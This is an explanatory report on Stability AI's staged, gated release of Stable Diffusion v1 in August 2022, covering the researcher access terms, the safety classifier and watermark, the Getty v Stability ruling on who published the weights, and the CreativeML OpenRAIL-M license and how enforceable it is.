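# Stability AI's Gated Researcher Release of Stable Diffusion v1 (August 10, 2022)

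## What was announced on August 10, 2022, and who released the model

On August 10, 2022, the British start-up Stability AI announced that researchers could request the weights of Stable Diffusion, a model that makes pictures from written descriptions. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. On August 22, the weights became free for anyone to download.

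### How the model works

A text-to-image model takes a written prompt, such as "a lighthouse in a storm", and produces a matching picture. Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, which learns to make pictures by learning to remove noise. The High Court's *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), an English judgment, explains the process plainly, drawing on a technical primer agreed between the two sides' experts. During training, software adds a random amount of noise to a captioned image, and the network has to predict that noise. The software then adjusts the network's weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction, and moves on to the next batch of images. A single picture changes the weights very little, so they mostly reflect patterns that many pictures share. To make a new image, the trained network starts from pure noise and removes it step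 by step, guided by the prompt, until only a picture remains.

Adding and removing noise pixel by pixel takes a lot of computation, since a color image of 512 by 512 pixels consists of nearly 800,000 numbers. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2022) moved this process into a compressed space. An autoencoder, a network that shrinks an image to a compact representation and can expand it again, first converts each picture into this "latent" form, which gives latent diffusion its name. The researchers reported competitive image quality with much less computation than diffusion models that work on pixels. Working in the compressed space also made the model small enough for a home computer. Thomas Brox, the expert witness for Stability AI in the English case, put the weights of the first version at 3.44 gigabytes. The image collection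 from which its training pictures came takes up about 220 terabytes.

A file of that size is easy to copy, which limits the publisher's control over the model. A company that runs a model as a hosted service keeps the weights on its own machines and processes every prompt there, so it can refuse requests, filter pictures and close accounts. DreamStudio, the web service through which Stability AI later offered Stable Diffusion, worked this way, and the High Court found that its users never received a copy of the model. But someone who downloads the weights can run them offline, change the surrounding code and train the model further on pictures they choose. The publisher doesn't see the prompts or the results, and cannot recall the file.

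People close to the release understood this. On August 8, two days before the announcement, Apolinário Passos of Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing models, raised it in a chat that the judge later quoted. He wrote that somebody might use the open model "without safety safeguards" to generate horrible things that a hosted service would have filtered, then post them as the work of Stable Diffusion. He suggested giving the academic model a different name from the commercial service, but both kept the same name.

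### What Stability AI announced

Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* is a short web page that mixes technical figures with enthusiastic quotes from the partners. The company called the event "the first stage of the release". In a staged release, successively larger groups get the model, with time in between to learn and adjust. Researchers could download the weights from Hugging Face once they were given access. The page linked to the code and to the model card, the document in which a model's makers describe its training data, intended uses and limits. The company said a public release would follow "soon" but gave no date.

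Stability AI said that Stable Diffusion needed under 10 gigabytes of graphics memory, within reach of a consumer graphics card, and made images of 512 by 512 pixels in a few seconds. The model had been trained over the previous month on Ezra-1, a cluster of 4,000 Nvidia A100 data-center chips, though Stability AI did not state how many of the chips the training run used. The core training set was LAION-Aesthetics, a selection of web images that a scoring model had picked out as "beautiful", based on ratings from early testers of Stable Diffusion.

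Stability AI first offered the weights of Stable Diffusion to researchers on August 10, 2022. More than 10,000 beta testers were already using the model to make 1.7 million images a day. Stability AI presented the release as a template for many more open models and promised to publish datasets of generated images for research.

In the announcement, Stability AI named no license, gave no criteria for who would count as a researcher, and reported no safety tests. The company said the beta test had yielded "numerous insights" but listed none of them, and a large number of users is evidence of demand and stable software, not of safety. The announcement mentions safety only in a quote from Passos, who was happy to help release the models "safely and ethically". It also quotes Christoph Schuhmann, the organizational lead of the dataset group LAION, as saying "100% open. 100% free", although the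 weights were available only on request that day.

Passos' chat message mentioned the talk on a server named "Safety Squad", so safety had been under discussion behind the scenes, but the announcement included none of that. Readers who wanted the reasons for the limits had to follow the link to the code repository. There, CompVis' *README from CompViz/stable-diffusion* explained that only academic researchers could have the checkpoints (saved copies of the weights at successive points in training), "to prevent misuse and harm". Rombach (2022), in *add link to access request form*, added the link to the request form at 4:59 p.m. Munich time the same day, so it was at most hours old when the first readers came.

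### Who contributed what

Six organizations appear in the announcement as partners, and their contributions were very unequal.

The method came from CompVis, Björn Ommer's research group at LMU Munich and formerly in Heidelberg. Robin Rombach, who worked there, and Patrick Esser of Runway, a company that makes AI tools for video and images, helped write the latent diffusion paper. The group posted the paper on December 20, 2021, published code and weights for its own earlier model the next day, and updated that model in April 2022. Both parties to the English case agreed that Stability AI had no responsibility for this earlier work, and Brox testified that the first Stable Diffusion built on its structure and code. Stability AI credited Esser and Rombach with leading the project.

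Stability AI supplied the computing power. Emad Mostaque, the company's founder and chief executive, agreed to let Rombach and another CompVis researcher train on a cluster that Stability AI had from Amazon. Ommer said afterwards the additional computing power and training examples had made the model one of the most powerful of its kind. The company also named its own generative AI team among the supporters and singled out its lead developer, Katherine Crowson, whose earlier work on diffusion models had informed the design.

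LAION, a nonprofit registered in Hamburg, supplied the data. Its LAION-5B dataset, published on March 31, 2022, lists 5.85 billion web addresses of images, each with a caption. Stability AI donated computing services to LAION around that time. In the announcement, Stability AI credited EleutherAI, a community that does open research on large models, with "support" but did not specify what EleutherAI did.

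People downloaded the weights from Hugging Face's servers, but the account there belonged to CompVis, the university group. On the account's page, CompVis describes itself as the host of the weights and lists four versions, v1-1 to v1-4, each trained further from the one before. A court later decided one point on the basis of who owned the account.

### Whose release it was

Many people thought Stable Diffusion was a Stability AI product, and the picture agency Getty Images sued the company on that assumption in January 2023. Getty argued that the model's makers had trained it on millions of Getty photographs without permission. By the end of the trial in June 2025, the only copyright claim left was "secondary infringement", which means importing or distributing an infringing copy. Getty argued that downloading the model in the United Kingdom counted as importing it. But people could download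 the first version, v1.1 to v1.4, only from the CompVis pages on Hugging Face and on GitHub, a code-sharing site. If Stability AI had not published the model on those pages, the copyright claim over the first version failed, as did any trade mark claim over images made with the downloaded copies.

Getty Images relied first on Stability AI's admission, in its formal defense, that it "launched" Stable Diffusion in August 2022. It also cited emails and chats from the preceding weeks. In June, Mostaque had asked an investor to support "our cutting edge open image model" and told Amazon that the CompVis team was "part of team stability now". On July 26 he wrote that "we" would release the model on the CompVis and Stability GitHub pages, with an announcement on August 5. When Schuhmann asked why a newer version could not be released immediately, Mostaque answered that he did not trust "model checkpoint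 proliferation ahead of launch". Getty Images took this evidence to show that Stability AI was raising money on its own product and deciding when and how to release it.

Mrs Justice Joanna Smith read "our" and "we" in the same messages as the ordinary way collaborators talk about joint work. Two days before the announcement, Schuhmann had asked whether the model would come out as a "cooperative Stability-EAI-LAION-Compvis effort", and nobody in the chat had objected. She accepted that Stability AI had been involved in the development, but not that the messages settled who controlled the release.

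The judge gave weight to where the files were hosted and whose names were on them. The August 10 and August 22 announcements both linked to CompVis pages. The Stability page on GitHub that Mostaque had mentioned in July did not yet exist. CompVis wrote on its page that a collaboration with Stability AI and Runway had made the model possible, and thanked Stability AI for a "generous compute donation". The August 22 license carried a copyright notice for "Robin Rombach and Patrick Esser and contributors", and Rombach did not join Stability AI until that autumn. The judge contrasted this with the release of version 2.0 in November 2022, when Stability AI sent people to "our GitHub", put the weights on its own Hugging Face page, and appeared in the license as a copyright owner. She held that the August links merely informed people where to find the model.

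The judge concluded that Stability AI was not directly liable for the release through the CompVis pages. Her conclusion is hard to fault on the question of who published the model. The terms that applied during the research stage, which she did not discuss, also support it. *Release under CreativeML Open RAIL M License* (Rombach and Esser, 2022) replaced those terms, a short text that had reserved all rights to "the authors" and had forbidden anyone to pass on the weights without their consent. Still, the chats show that Mostaque had a say in the timing and in which checkpoints to hold back, and a company can influence a release considerably without being its publisher.

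As the judge explained, a party that funds, commissions or even procures an infringement by someone else is not directly liable for it. To rely on that kind of influence, Getty Images would have had to plead that Stability AI was jointly liable with the researchers, and it had expressly given up that argument in March 2025. So the court never decided whether Stability AI shared responsibility for the release. It also did not have to decide who had chosen to restrict access between August 10 and August 22, or who approved the applicants, because the dispute concerned publication to the general public.

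The evidence was also thin. It consisted almost entirely of documents, and the day before Richard Vencu, who had taken part in several of the chats, was due to testify, Stability AI withdrew him as a witness. The judge thought he might have given material evidence on the release, but she drew no inference against the company because the documents pointed against one.

The finding also covers only the CompVis pages. Stability AI accepted that it had made the first version available through its own API, and v1.4 through DreamStudio. It could be liable for images from those services, and Getty Images won in part on trade marks, over generated images that bore imitations of its watermarks. *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, describes that infringement as "extremely limited" and historic.

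Getty Images has appealed on a different point, the dismissal of its secondary copyright infringement claim. In a further ruling of December 16, 2025, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), the same High Court judge gave it permission to appeal and refused Stability AI permission to challenge the trade mark findings. She had dismissed Getty's claim because the weights do not store or reproduce the training pictures and so, in her view, cannot be an "infringing copy". She called whether that reading of the statute is right "a pure question of law", on which reasonable lawyers may differ. The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in 2026, according to *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*, an analysis by the law firm Pinsent Masons.

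The judge's ruling did not list the grounds of appeal. But who published the first version is a question of fact, and nothing in the permission to appeal suggests that Getty Images is reopening it. If the appeal succeeds, the consequences for Stability AI should therefore start with version 2.0, which the company published under its own name.

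## How researchers got access, and what the restriction was for

Between August 10 and August 22, only people whose requests had been approved could download the Stable Diffusion weights. The arrangement combined a staged release, which gives different groups a model at different times, with gated access, which limits who can get it.

### Staged release and gated access

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) compares ways of releasing generative AI, from fully closed to fully open. In a staged release, developers use the time between stages to watch for malicious users and study possible harms. In a gated release, they select who gets access in order to block risky or unintended uses. A developer can do either without the other, for example by releasing successively larger versions of a model to everyone, or by limiting access to a fixed group of applicants.

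OpenAI's 2019 release of GPT-2, a language model, is the best-known example of a staged release. The company published four increasingly capable versions over nine months, starting with the smallest, and studied the risks in the meantime, partly with outside partners. Stability AI instead expanded the audience at each stage while the model hardly changed, so the first researchers to download the Stable Diffusion weights had nearly everything the public would get twelve days later.

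Gating works better for a hosted service than for downloadable files. Solaiman called it "unreliable as a technical mechanism" for downloads, because researchers in the same circles share files and the publisher cannot monitor this. She still considered it a useful barrier. Hugging Face, her employer at the time, uses the terms more loosely. In its *Ethical guidelines for developing the Diffusers library*, "staged release" means restricting access to a repository, which is gating.

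Solaiman cited Stable Diffusion as an attempt at staged release in which a hosted model came before the weights. Her short account leaves out the release to researchers. The model came out in three stages: a hosted test, downloads for approved researchers, and downloads for everyone.

### Beta testers and researchers

The more than 10,000 beta testers used the model through Discord, a chat platform, where they typed prompts and received images but had no access to the weights. Stability AI admitted them in waves, according to The Decoder's *Open Source DALL-E "Stable Diffusion" is now available via website* (2022). Researchers signed up separately, according to *Stable Diffusion*, an article published that week by the machine-learning tools company Weights & Biases. The researchers received three checkpoints, v1.1 to v1.3.

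Press reports put the number of researchers at about 1,000. ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022), published on August 18, gave "just over a thousand", and the French AI magazine ActuIA repeated the rounded figure after the public release. Stability AI gave no number in either of its announcements. ETCentric also wrote that the researchers received the "code", which anyone could already get from GitHub. The figure is plausible as an order of magnitude, but it's unclear whether it refers to people who applied, were approved or downloaded the files.

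Ten thousand people typing prompts will quickly turn up strange or offensive pictures, but they can't find out what happens when someone removes a filter or trains the model further on photographs of a particular person. Doing either requires the model file, so among outsiders only the researchers could study those risks before the public release.

### What the developers said the restriction was for

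The developers explained the restriction in the README, the introductory text of the CompVis code repository. Rombach and Esser deleted the explanation on August 22, but the repository's change history preserves it. The developers said they wanted to prevent misuse and harm, and that research into the safe deployment of such models was "an ongoing effort". They called the release "an experiment in safe and community-driven publication" and said they were working on a public release with a more permissive license. 80 Level's *Developers of Stable Diffusion Release the AI's Code*, a report for game artists, repeated the explanation.

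The README said access was restricted to keep the weights from people who would misuse them, and it also presented the restriction as a period of preparation. The developers did not say what question they wanted the experiment to answer, or what result would have made them postpone the public release.

The research stage may have been a late addition. In the July 26 chat, Mostaque planned the release for the same day as the announcement and wrote that Esser and Rombach "would like to release as Apache", a standard open-source license that lets people use software for any purpose. The passages the High Court quoted contain no mention of a researcher stage. Two weeks later the same two developers were reserving all rights and taking access requests, and no public record explains the change.

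The only part of the safety discussion that survives is Passos' chat message of August 8, in which he proposed separate names for the open model and the commercial service. He wrote that he was wearing his "PR/Branding hat". He argued that if someone made horrible pictures with a purely academic model, its developers could respond to blame by pointing to the model card, which acknowledged the biases and advised against use in production. That had worked for the earlier latent diffusion model. He thought that if a commercial service had the same name, the two would be hard to separate in a backlash.

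A new name would have protected the service's reputation without changing what anyone could do with the weights. On August 21, the day before the public release, The Decoder reported that DreamStudio restricted sexual and violent prompts but that the downloadable model would not. The developers did include a filter in the public package, though users could remove it.

The README described the restriction as a precaution while safety research continued, which would have justified keeping it longer. Mostaque's public comments gave little reason for a long restriction. The Decoder quoted him as saying that many AI enthusiasts were "paternalistic and somewhat condescending" in not trusting society. He expected the technology to become common anyway, and hundreds of thousands of developers to help counter the harms.

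### The terms researchers accepted

The research license was only a few sentences long. Rombach (2022) replaced the MIT license with it in *stable diffusion*, a commit to the repository. The MIT license allowed anyone to copy, alter and sell the group's earlier code, but the new license reserved all rights, so researchers had only the permissions the authors chose to give.

The license barred researchers from distributing the weights "directly or indirectly" without the authors' consent, even to a colleague in the same laboratory. It did not mention Stability AI or specify whether a researcher who trained the model further could share the altered version. The gated release depended on the ban on distribution, which somebody broke before the public release.

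Researchers also could not distribute "harmful, offensive, dehumanizing content" made with the weights, or anything on the model card's list of misuses. The list included impersonating people without their consent, disinformation, extreme violence and sharing copyrighted material in breach of its terms. Rombach and Esser had taken it from the model card of DALL-E Mini, a smaller image generator, and noted that it applied in the same way to their model. The ban covered only distribution, so a safety researcher could use the model to produce disturbing images but, on a literal reading, could not print them in a paper.

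Under the last term, the weights were for "research purposes only". The license did not define research, and the model card's examples of it were broad. They included the safe deployment of potentially harmful models and the study of their biases, but also making artworks and building "educational or creative tools". An illustrator trying out the model could have claimed to be within the terms. The README had a narrower description, academic research, and the license did not specify which description applied.

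The license had no end date and included no instructions for handling the files after a study ended. It also did not require researchers to report anything, which matters more if the release is seen as an experiment. A researcher who found a serious flaw could tell the developers, tell the public or keep quiet.

### How the request worked

Applicants followed a link in the README to a request form and, once approved, logged in to Hugging Face to download the files. No known record shows what the form asked, who judged the answers, or how many applicants were rejected. The only related source is XinReality's wiki entry *Stability AI*, which lists a "Researcher Access Form" for early versions of models the company supported, or for grants. If this was the form used in August, Stability AI probably helped choose the researchers. But the entry dates from December 2022 or later and does not connect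 the form with CompVis.

In Esser's *Merge branch 'add_safety_checker'*, a change made before the public release, the script downloads files from the v1.3 repository using an access token, a code that identifies the user's account. Hugging Face could therefore refuse the files to anyone without approval, but it checked only at the time of download.

After August 22, the files were still gated, but anyone could get them by ticking a box to accept the new license and agreeing to share an email address and username with the developers. The first version of the notice included the line "don't worry you are just one click away!", which a Hugging Face employee with the username meg removed in *Changing gated access wording*. The day after the public release, meg's *Updating gated access wording to be more serious about license* (2022) proposed new wording for the page of v1.3, the most advanced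 checkpoint the researchers had received, which was by then open to everyone. The model card on that page, Hugging Face's *stable diffusion v1 3*, still described the model as "intended for research purposes only", although the new license allowed commercial use.

### What changed by August 22

In *Stable Diffusion Public Release*, Stability AI said it had been working on a safe and ethical release, "incorporating data from our beta model tests and community". It did not mention findings from the researchers. It also did not say which changes came from the tests, so the table lists the origin that the developers gave for each change.

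| New by August 22 | Origin the developers gave |
|---|---|
| CreativeML OpenRAIL-M license | Work with Hugging Face's legal and ethics teams, adapted from an existing family of AI licenses |
| Safety classifier | Work with Hugging Face and the cloud company CoreWeave |
| Invisible watermark | None |
| Checkpoint v1.4 | "A few extra training steps" |
| Revised model card | None |

The safety classifier is a second network that checks each finished picture for explicit content. If it flags one, the release script replaces the picture with rick.jpeg, an internet joke about the singer Rick Astley. Patrick von Platen of Hugging Face wrote the code that added the classifier to the script. The version Esser merged flipped every saved picture across its diagonal, a mistake the developers had fixed by the public release. The classifier's weights got their own page, CompVis' *stable-diffusion-safety-checker*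 (2022), only on August 22. All this looks like work done quickly to meet a deadline. Solaiman noted that the filter mainly stopped sexual images and let violence and gore through, although the model card listed "egregious violence and gore" as a misuse.

The official script adds an invisible watermark to each picture to help people recognize machine-made images. The watermark encodes the text "StableDiffusionV1", which a small program can detect. But the script adds it after the model has finished, so anyone who runs the weights with other software gets unmarked pictures.

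Rombach and Esser trained checkpoints v1.3 and v1.4 from v1.2, on the same data and by the same method. The public version, v1.4, differed from v1.3 only in being trained for 225,000 steps rather than 195,000, so it was not a safety measure.

If the developers learned something during those days, it most likely appears in the model card. They added that they had not removed duplicate pictures from the training data and had observed "some degree of memorization" of images that appear there repeatedly, meaning the model could sometimes reproduce a training picture. They also strengthened the passage on bias, adding advice to use viewer discretion regardless of the prompt. The developers credited nobody for these additions, so a researcher or beta tester may have prompted them, or the developers may have noticed the problems themselves.

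On August 10, Stability AI promised to share its "learnings in the coming weeks", but it does not appear to have published any. The August 22 announcement contains no test results, only a request for more feedback. People outside the company collected some of the testers' pictures and made them available for research. The High Court described one such collection, DiffusionDB, which held 14 million images in January 2025 and came from the public Stable Diffusion Discord server.

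### Whether twelve days could be enough

Solaiman wrote that substantial research on how a system affects people generally takes several weeks, often months and sometimes years. The gated stage lasted only twelve days. A researcher who applied on the first day had to wait for approval, set up the model, design a study and run it before anyone could act on the result. Stability AI never said how long the stage would last, so researchers could not plan studies around it. A few people with the weights can discover in an afternoon that a filter misses violent images or that the model reproduces a well-known photograph, but the developers announced no procedure for collecting even these quick findings.

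One could argue that the developers never promised to finish the safety research before the public release. They wrote in the README that they were preparing a public release with a license that took account of ethics. The period was productive as preparation, since within twelve days they had the license, a classifier and a watermark.

But preparing for the public release did not require giving outside researchers the weights. Lawyers can draft a license and engineers can build a filter while the weights stay on the developers' own machines. Sharing them with around a thousand researchers made sense if the developers wanted the researchers' findings or just wanted to let them start early. An early start is a real benefit, perhaps the main one, but it does not make the later public release any safer.

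The developers had also not resolved the concern they gave as the reason for the gate. In the August 22 README, they still described research on safe and ethical deployment as "an ongoing effort". They now advised against using the weights in products "without additional safety mechanisms and considerations", a milder measure than limiting access to researchers.

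## The CreativeML OpenRAIL-M license that replaced the research terms

CreativeML OpenRAIL-M, the license usually associated with Stable Diffusion, is dated August 22, 2022, and came with the public release. It replaced the short research license that had covered the weights during the gated stage. From then on, the developers relied on the new license and a removable filter to limit misuse.

### Where the license came from

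Rombach and Esser adapted the license from the one written for the language model BLOOM. In the README, they credited BigScience, the research workshop that developed BLOOM, and the RAIL Initiative, a group that drafts "Responsible AI Licenses". According to the RAIL Initiative, the BLOOM license was the first open license written specifically for a machine-learning model.

The RAIL Initiative's *BigScience Open RAIL-M License*, a post introducing a general version of the BLOOM terms, explains the name. After BLOOM came out, many people asked whether they could redistribute it. They could, but the word "RAIL" didn't make that clear, and the models OPT-175 and SEER had similar licenses that permitted only research. The initiative therefore added "Open" to the name of licenses that allow free use and redistribution but forbid certain behavior. The "M" stands for "model". Under this scheme,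 the Stable Diffusion terms of August 10 were closer to the research-only licenses.

Less than four weeks before the public release, Rombach and Esser wanted the Apache license, according to the chat message from Mostaque that the High Court quoted. That license would not have allowed a list of forbidden uses. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) explains that Apache grants broad, unconditional rights, does not require recipients to accept it, and lists all the conditions a distributor has to meet, which leaves "no doctrinal room" for limits on later use.

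Hugging Face is the most likely influence on the change. Its legal and ethics teams worked on the release, and the RAIL Initiative's post listed Carlos Muñoz Ferrandis, who had a Hugging Face email address, as one of its contacts.

### What the license allows and requires

Most of the text resembles an ordinary open-source license. Clause 2 gives everyone a free, worldwide and irrevocable copyright license to copy, share and sublicense the model and versions derived from it. Clause 3 adds a patent license, which ends for any user who sues claiming that the model infringes a patent.

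Under clause 4, anyone who shares the model or an altered version must include a copy of the license, keep the copyright notices and mark the files they changed. Clause 4(a) also requires them to include the use restrictions as an "enforceable provision" in any agreement governing the next person's use, and to notify that person of the restrictions. People who alter the model may otherwise choose their own terms for their version.

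The license defines "Distribution" to include offering the model as a hosted service, so a website cannot avoid the conditions by keeping the weights on its own servers. "Derivatives" include fine-tuned versions, which are trained further on new pictures, and new models trained on the original's output to imitate it.

Clause 5 forbids the uses listed in Attachment A and requires users to impose the same restrictions on their own users. Under clause 6, the licensor claims no rights in images generated with the model, and whoever generates them is accountable for them.

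Clause 7 is more unusual. It reserves the licensor's right to restrict use that violates the license, "remotely or otherwise", and requires users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version. In a 2022 post for Tidelift, a company he co-founded, the open-source lawyer Luis Villa called this "in some ways the most radical clause" because it gives an outsider control over running systems. He also asked what should happen if an update blocks a function that a user has added. The clause has little practical effect on downloaded weights, however, because the licensor has no connection to them.

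The license doesn't require anyone to keep the safety classifier or the invisible watermark. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2024) describe a stricter California law, under which covered companies must require licensees to preserve a system's ability to mark its output as AI-generated. If a company learns that a licensee has removed that ability, it must revoke the license within 96 hours.

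### The eleven prohibited uses

Attachment A begins by banning use of the model to break any applicable law. It also bans using the model to exploit or harm minors, spread verifiably false information in order to harm others, spread personal information that can be used to harm someone, or defame or harass people.

Another four items, on unfair treatment or manipulation, forbid fully automated decisions that damage someone's legal rights, discrimination based on protected characteristics, harmful treatment based on social behavior or personality, and exploiting a group's vulnerabilities in ways likely to cause harm. The last two items forbid use for medical advice and for the administration of justice, including law enforcement and asylum decisions.

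Much of this list fits a language model better than an image generator. The item on justice gives "text profiling" as an example of a way to predict crime, which is an unlikely use for an image generator. No item mentions sexual images or violence.

The table compares the license with the research terms it replaced.

| | Research terms | CreativeML OpenRAIL-M |
|---|---|---|
| Passing on the weights | Only with the authors' consent | Allowed, if the use restrictions are passed on too |
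| Commercial use | Not allowed | Allowed |
| Altered versions | Not mentioned | Allowed, under the same use restrictions |
| Harmful content | No distribution of harmful or offensive images, or of content on the model card's misuse list | No use of the model for the eleven listed purposes |

The new license was stricter about harmful content in one respect and looser in another. The research terms forbade only distribution, while Attachment A covers use, so someone can break the new license without showing a picture to anybody. But the research terms incorporated the model card's misuse list, including its ban on extreme violence, and the new license is only "informed by" the model card. Someone who shared a gory picture that targeted nobody would probably have broken the old terms but not the new ones.

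### How the license applies to a sexual image of a real person

Suppose a hobbyist fine-tunes v1.4 on photographs of an actress and uploads the result. A small company offers this version on its website, and a customer uses it to make a sexual image of the actress.

Clause 5 of the license permits the fine-tuning. Uploading the result is distribution, so the hobbyist has to include the license and bind the company to the use restrictions. Training the model to humiliate the actress would already be a breach.

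A company that offers the model as an online service is also distributing it, even though its customers download nothing. It has to put the restrictions in its terms of service and require customers to follow them. Stability AI described much the same duty on August 22, when it told operators to make the license available to the end users of any service. The company does not have to filter prompts or check the pictures, so including the restrictions in its terms is arguably enough to meet its obligation.

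The license defines "You" to include anyone who uses the model through an application such as an image generator, so by its wording it applies directly to the website's customers. But a customer may never have seen the license, and a court would more readily enforce the website's own terms, which the customer accepted when signing up.

It's less clear which prohibition the customer has broken. The closest are the bans on harassment and defamation, on harmful personal information, and on illegal use. If the customer posts the picture to humiliate the actress, the harassment ban clearly applies. If the customer keeps it private, the answer may depend on whether local law forbids making it. If the person in the picture were a child, the ban on exploiting minors would apply.

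The actress cannot sue under the license, because she is not a party to it. She would have to rely on laws covering privacy, defamation or intimate images. Rombach and Esser could try to sue under the license, as the copyright owners named in the notice, and perhaps the unnamed "contributors" could too. The company could act against its customer under its own terms, and the hobbyist could act against the company if the two had an agreement.

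The copyright notice does not name Stability AI, but the company could try to claim a right to sue because the definition of "Licensor" extends to entities "distributing the Model", and it offered v1.4 through DreamStudio. That claim would be awkward because Stability AI later persuaded the High Court that CompVis, not Stability AI, had published the downloadable weights.

### Whether the licensors could enforce it

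A copyright license is useful against a violator only if copyright protects the licensed material. Henderson and Lemley doubt that it protects model weights, which a court could see as purely functional. Villa similarly argued that people make creative choices when they set up the training, but the result is a long list of numbers that resembles data more than expression. If someone accused him of breaking such a license, his first defense would probably be that he did not need one.

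The licensors could also rely on contract law, but a contract generally binds only the people who agreed to it. Henderson and Lemley also note that some American courts will not enforce a contract that forbids copying that copyright law allows. Their analysis concerns the United States, and the license does not specify which country's law applies.

This makes the click-through on Hugging Face more important than it looks. Before downloading, people had to tick a box next to the words "I have read the License and agree with its terms", which is good evidence of a contract. On August 23, meg proposed sterner wording, which was added to the v1.4 page the next day. In a similar change, meg replaced "We claim no rights on the outputs" with "CompVis claims no rights on the outputs". The acceptance page therefore made CompVis appear to be the other party, although the license itself named Rombach,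 Esser and contributors.

A person who got the file from a friend or a leaked copy never ticked the box. Clause 4 requires the friend to pass on the license, but the recipient does not have to sign or click anything.

The developers' right to license the weights is also disputed. In *Legal issue(s)*, a complaint on CompVis' Hugging Face page, a person with copyrighted works in the training data argued that nobody had established who owned the rights in the model. The complainant wanted the license withdrawn and replaced with terms limited to nonprofit scientific and cultural uses, but did not want the model removed. CompVis had not replied on the page by the complainant's deadline. The High Court's later finding that the weights do not store the training pictures weakens the argument that the model is a copy of them, at least in England, but it does not settle who owns the weights.

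Nobody is known to have sued to enforce the license of Stable Diffusion v1. As of 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no model creator that had sought damages or a court order over such terms, although some had suspended accounts. They called image generators like Stable Diffusion "perfect test cases", since many people had used them to make intimate images without consent. In August 2024, the San Francisco City Attorney, rather than a model creator, filed a lawsuit over such images against the owners of websites that misused open models.

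Henderson and Lemley doubt that cost explains the lack of lawsuits, because the companies involved are among the largest in the world. Their argument is less convincing for Stable Diffusion v1, whose named licensors were two researchers. Even with a sound legal case, the two would have had to find anonymous users in many countries and either pay for the litigation or find lawyers willing to work for free.

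The RAIL Initiative leaves enforcement to each licensor's discretion and argues that the possibility of a lawsuit deters misuse even when nobody sues. Villa thought the deterrent effect depended on the user. He thought the ban on medical advice would probably have some effect, because hospitals and medical device makers have compliance departments. He expected the harassment ban to be "completely ineffective", because serial harassers do not read license agreements.

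It seems most useful to judge the license by whom it can influence. It can influence companies with a reputation to protect and a legal department, including hosting services that might otherwise allow anything, but it offers little protection against someone who wants to harm another person and can run the model on their own graphics card.

### Whether the restrictions survive in derived models

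The restrictions reach later users only if each distributor passes them on. Recent studies suggest that many don't, although the results depend heavily on what the researchers count.

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) compared fine-tuned models on Hugging Face with the models they came from. The license label changed in about 15% of the 320,065 pairs. These changes were usually from a restrictive license to a more permissive one, and CreativeML OpenRAIL-M was among the licenses that developers tended to leave behind. The study concluded that pressure toward openness outweighs the fear of legal enforcement.

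License labels are lost much more often when a model becomes part of an application. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust the Label*, traced 232,270 chains from a dataset through a model to an application on GitHub. Where the licenses were known, labels for AI-specific licenses, a group that includes OpenRAIL and Meta's Llama license, were kept in only 4.2% of the steps from model to application. Most of the applications had a permissive license instead. For StarCoder, a code-writing model with an AI-specific license, 314 of the 321 applications with a known license had dropped the label.

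An earlier audit by the same team, *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025), found an even lower rate, 0.4%, with a different sample and method. It also found that 35.5% of steps from model to application removed restrictive terms.

Both studies compared license labels, and an application's label normally describes its own code, so these figures do not mean that more than 95% of applications break the rules. CreativeML OpenRAIL-M lets developers license their own code however they like, provided they pass the model's restrictions on to users. Some applications also fetch the weights from Hugging Face instead of including a copy, so the user gets the model from a page that displays the original license. Still, people who read only the application's license will not learn about the restrictions.

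Supporters of these licenses acknowledge the problem. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use*, call tools for tracking adherence "severely lacking". Software can scan code to check whether an application uses a model, but not whether someone is using the model to harass people. McDuff and colleagues suggest public channels for reporting violations, and watermarks or model "fingerprints" that could help trace an output to its source.

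### The dispute over the word "open"

The RAIL Initiative calls the license open because anyone can use the model for free, alter it and share it. In its view, the restrictions add responsibility without removing those freedoms, and someone whose harmless use is banned can ask the licensor for permission.

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, objects to users having to ask for permission. Its definition includes the freedom to use software for any purpose. The OSI's *Open Source AI Definition 1.0* applies the same principle to AI by requiring that the terms for a model's weights assure the freedom to use, study, modify and share them. The OSI said that BLOOM, whose license was the basis for Stable Diffusion's, would probably meet the AI definition if its legal terms changed.

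By that standard, CreativeML OpenRAIL-M is not an open-source license, and Villa agreed. But he thought it might become the most important license of the next three to five years, because developers were already building on Stable Diffusion and companies would have to deal with the license's terms.

The prediction was partly right. Earlier research cited by McDuff and colleagues found that licenses restricting behavior went from almost none to over 20% of licensed models in the 18 months from mid-2022. In their own 2025 survey of Hugging Face, the share was 12.1%, compared with 61.5% for open-source licenses. These counts include the licenses that Meta and Google wrote for their own models, so behavioral restrictions spread further than the specific license that Rombach and Esser chose.

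### The licenses Stability AI uses now

Stability AI released version 2.0 in November 2022 under a closely related license, CreativeML Open RAIL++-M. In *Implications of AI for the Creative Process*, a document for the US Congress, the company called it "our ethical use license" and said it prohibited unlawful, exploitative or misleading use.

The company has since moved to terms that also depend on revenue. Under its Community License, from July 2024, people and organizations with less than $1 million in annual revenue can use its main models for free, as Stability AI's *Select a license* explains. Larger businesses need a paid license for commercial use. Stability AI's *License Update* described the change as a recommitment to "our core open source principles", but the European Open Source AI Index notes that the OSI has not approved the license.

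Stability AI's content restrictions are more specific than in 2022. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) bans intimate images made without consent, and sexually explicit content in general. It applies even to people who run the weights on their own machines. The policy's stated penalty is loss of access to the company's products and services. Stability AI can also revoke the Community License for violations, according to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in companies' terms and last captured the license page in August 2026. The copyright license for Stable Diffusion v1 is irrevocable, so the company's newer terms do not replace it for people who already have those weights.

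## The leak of the weights before the public release

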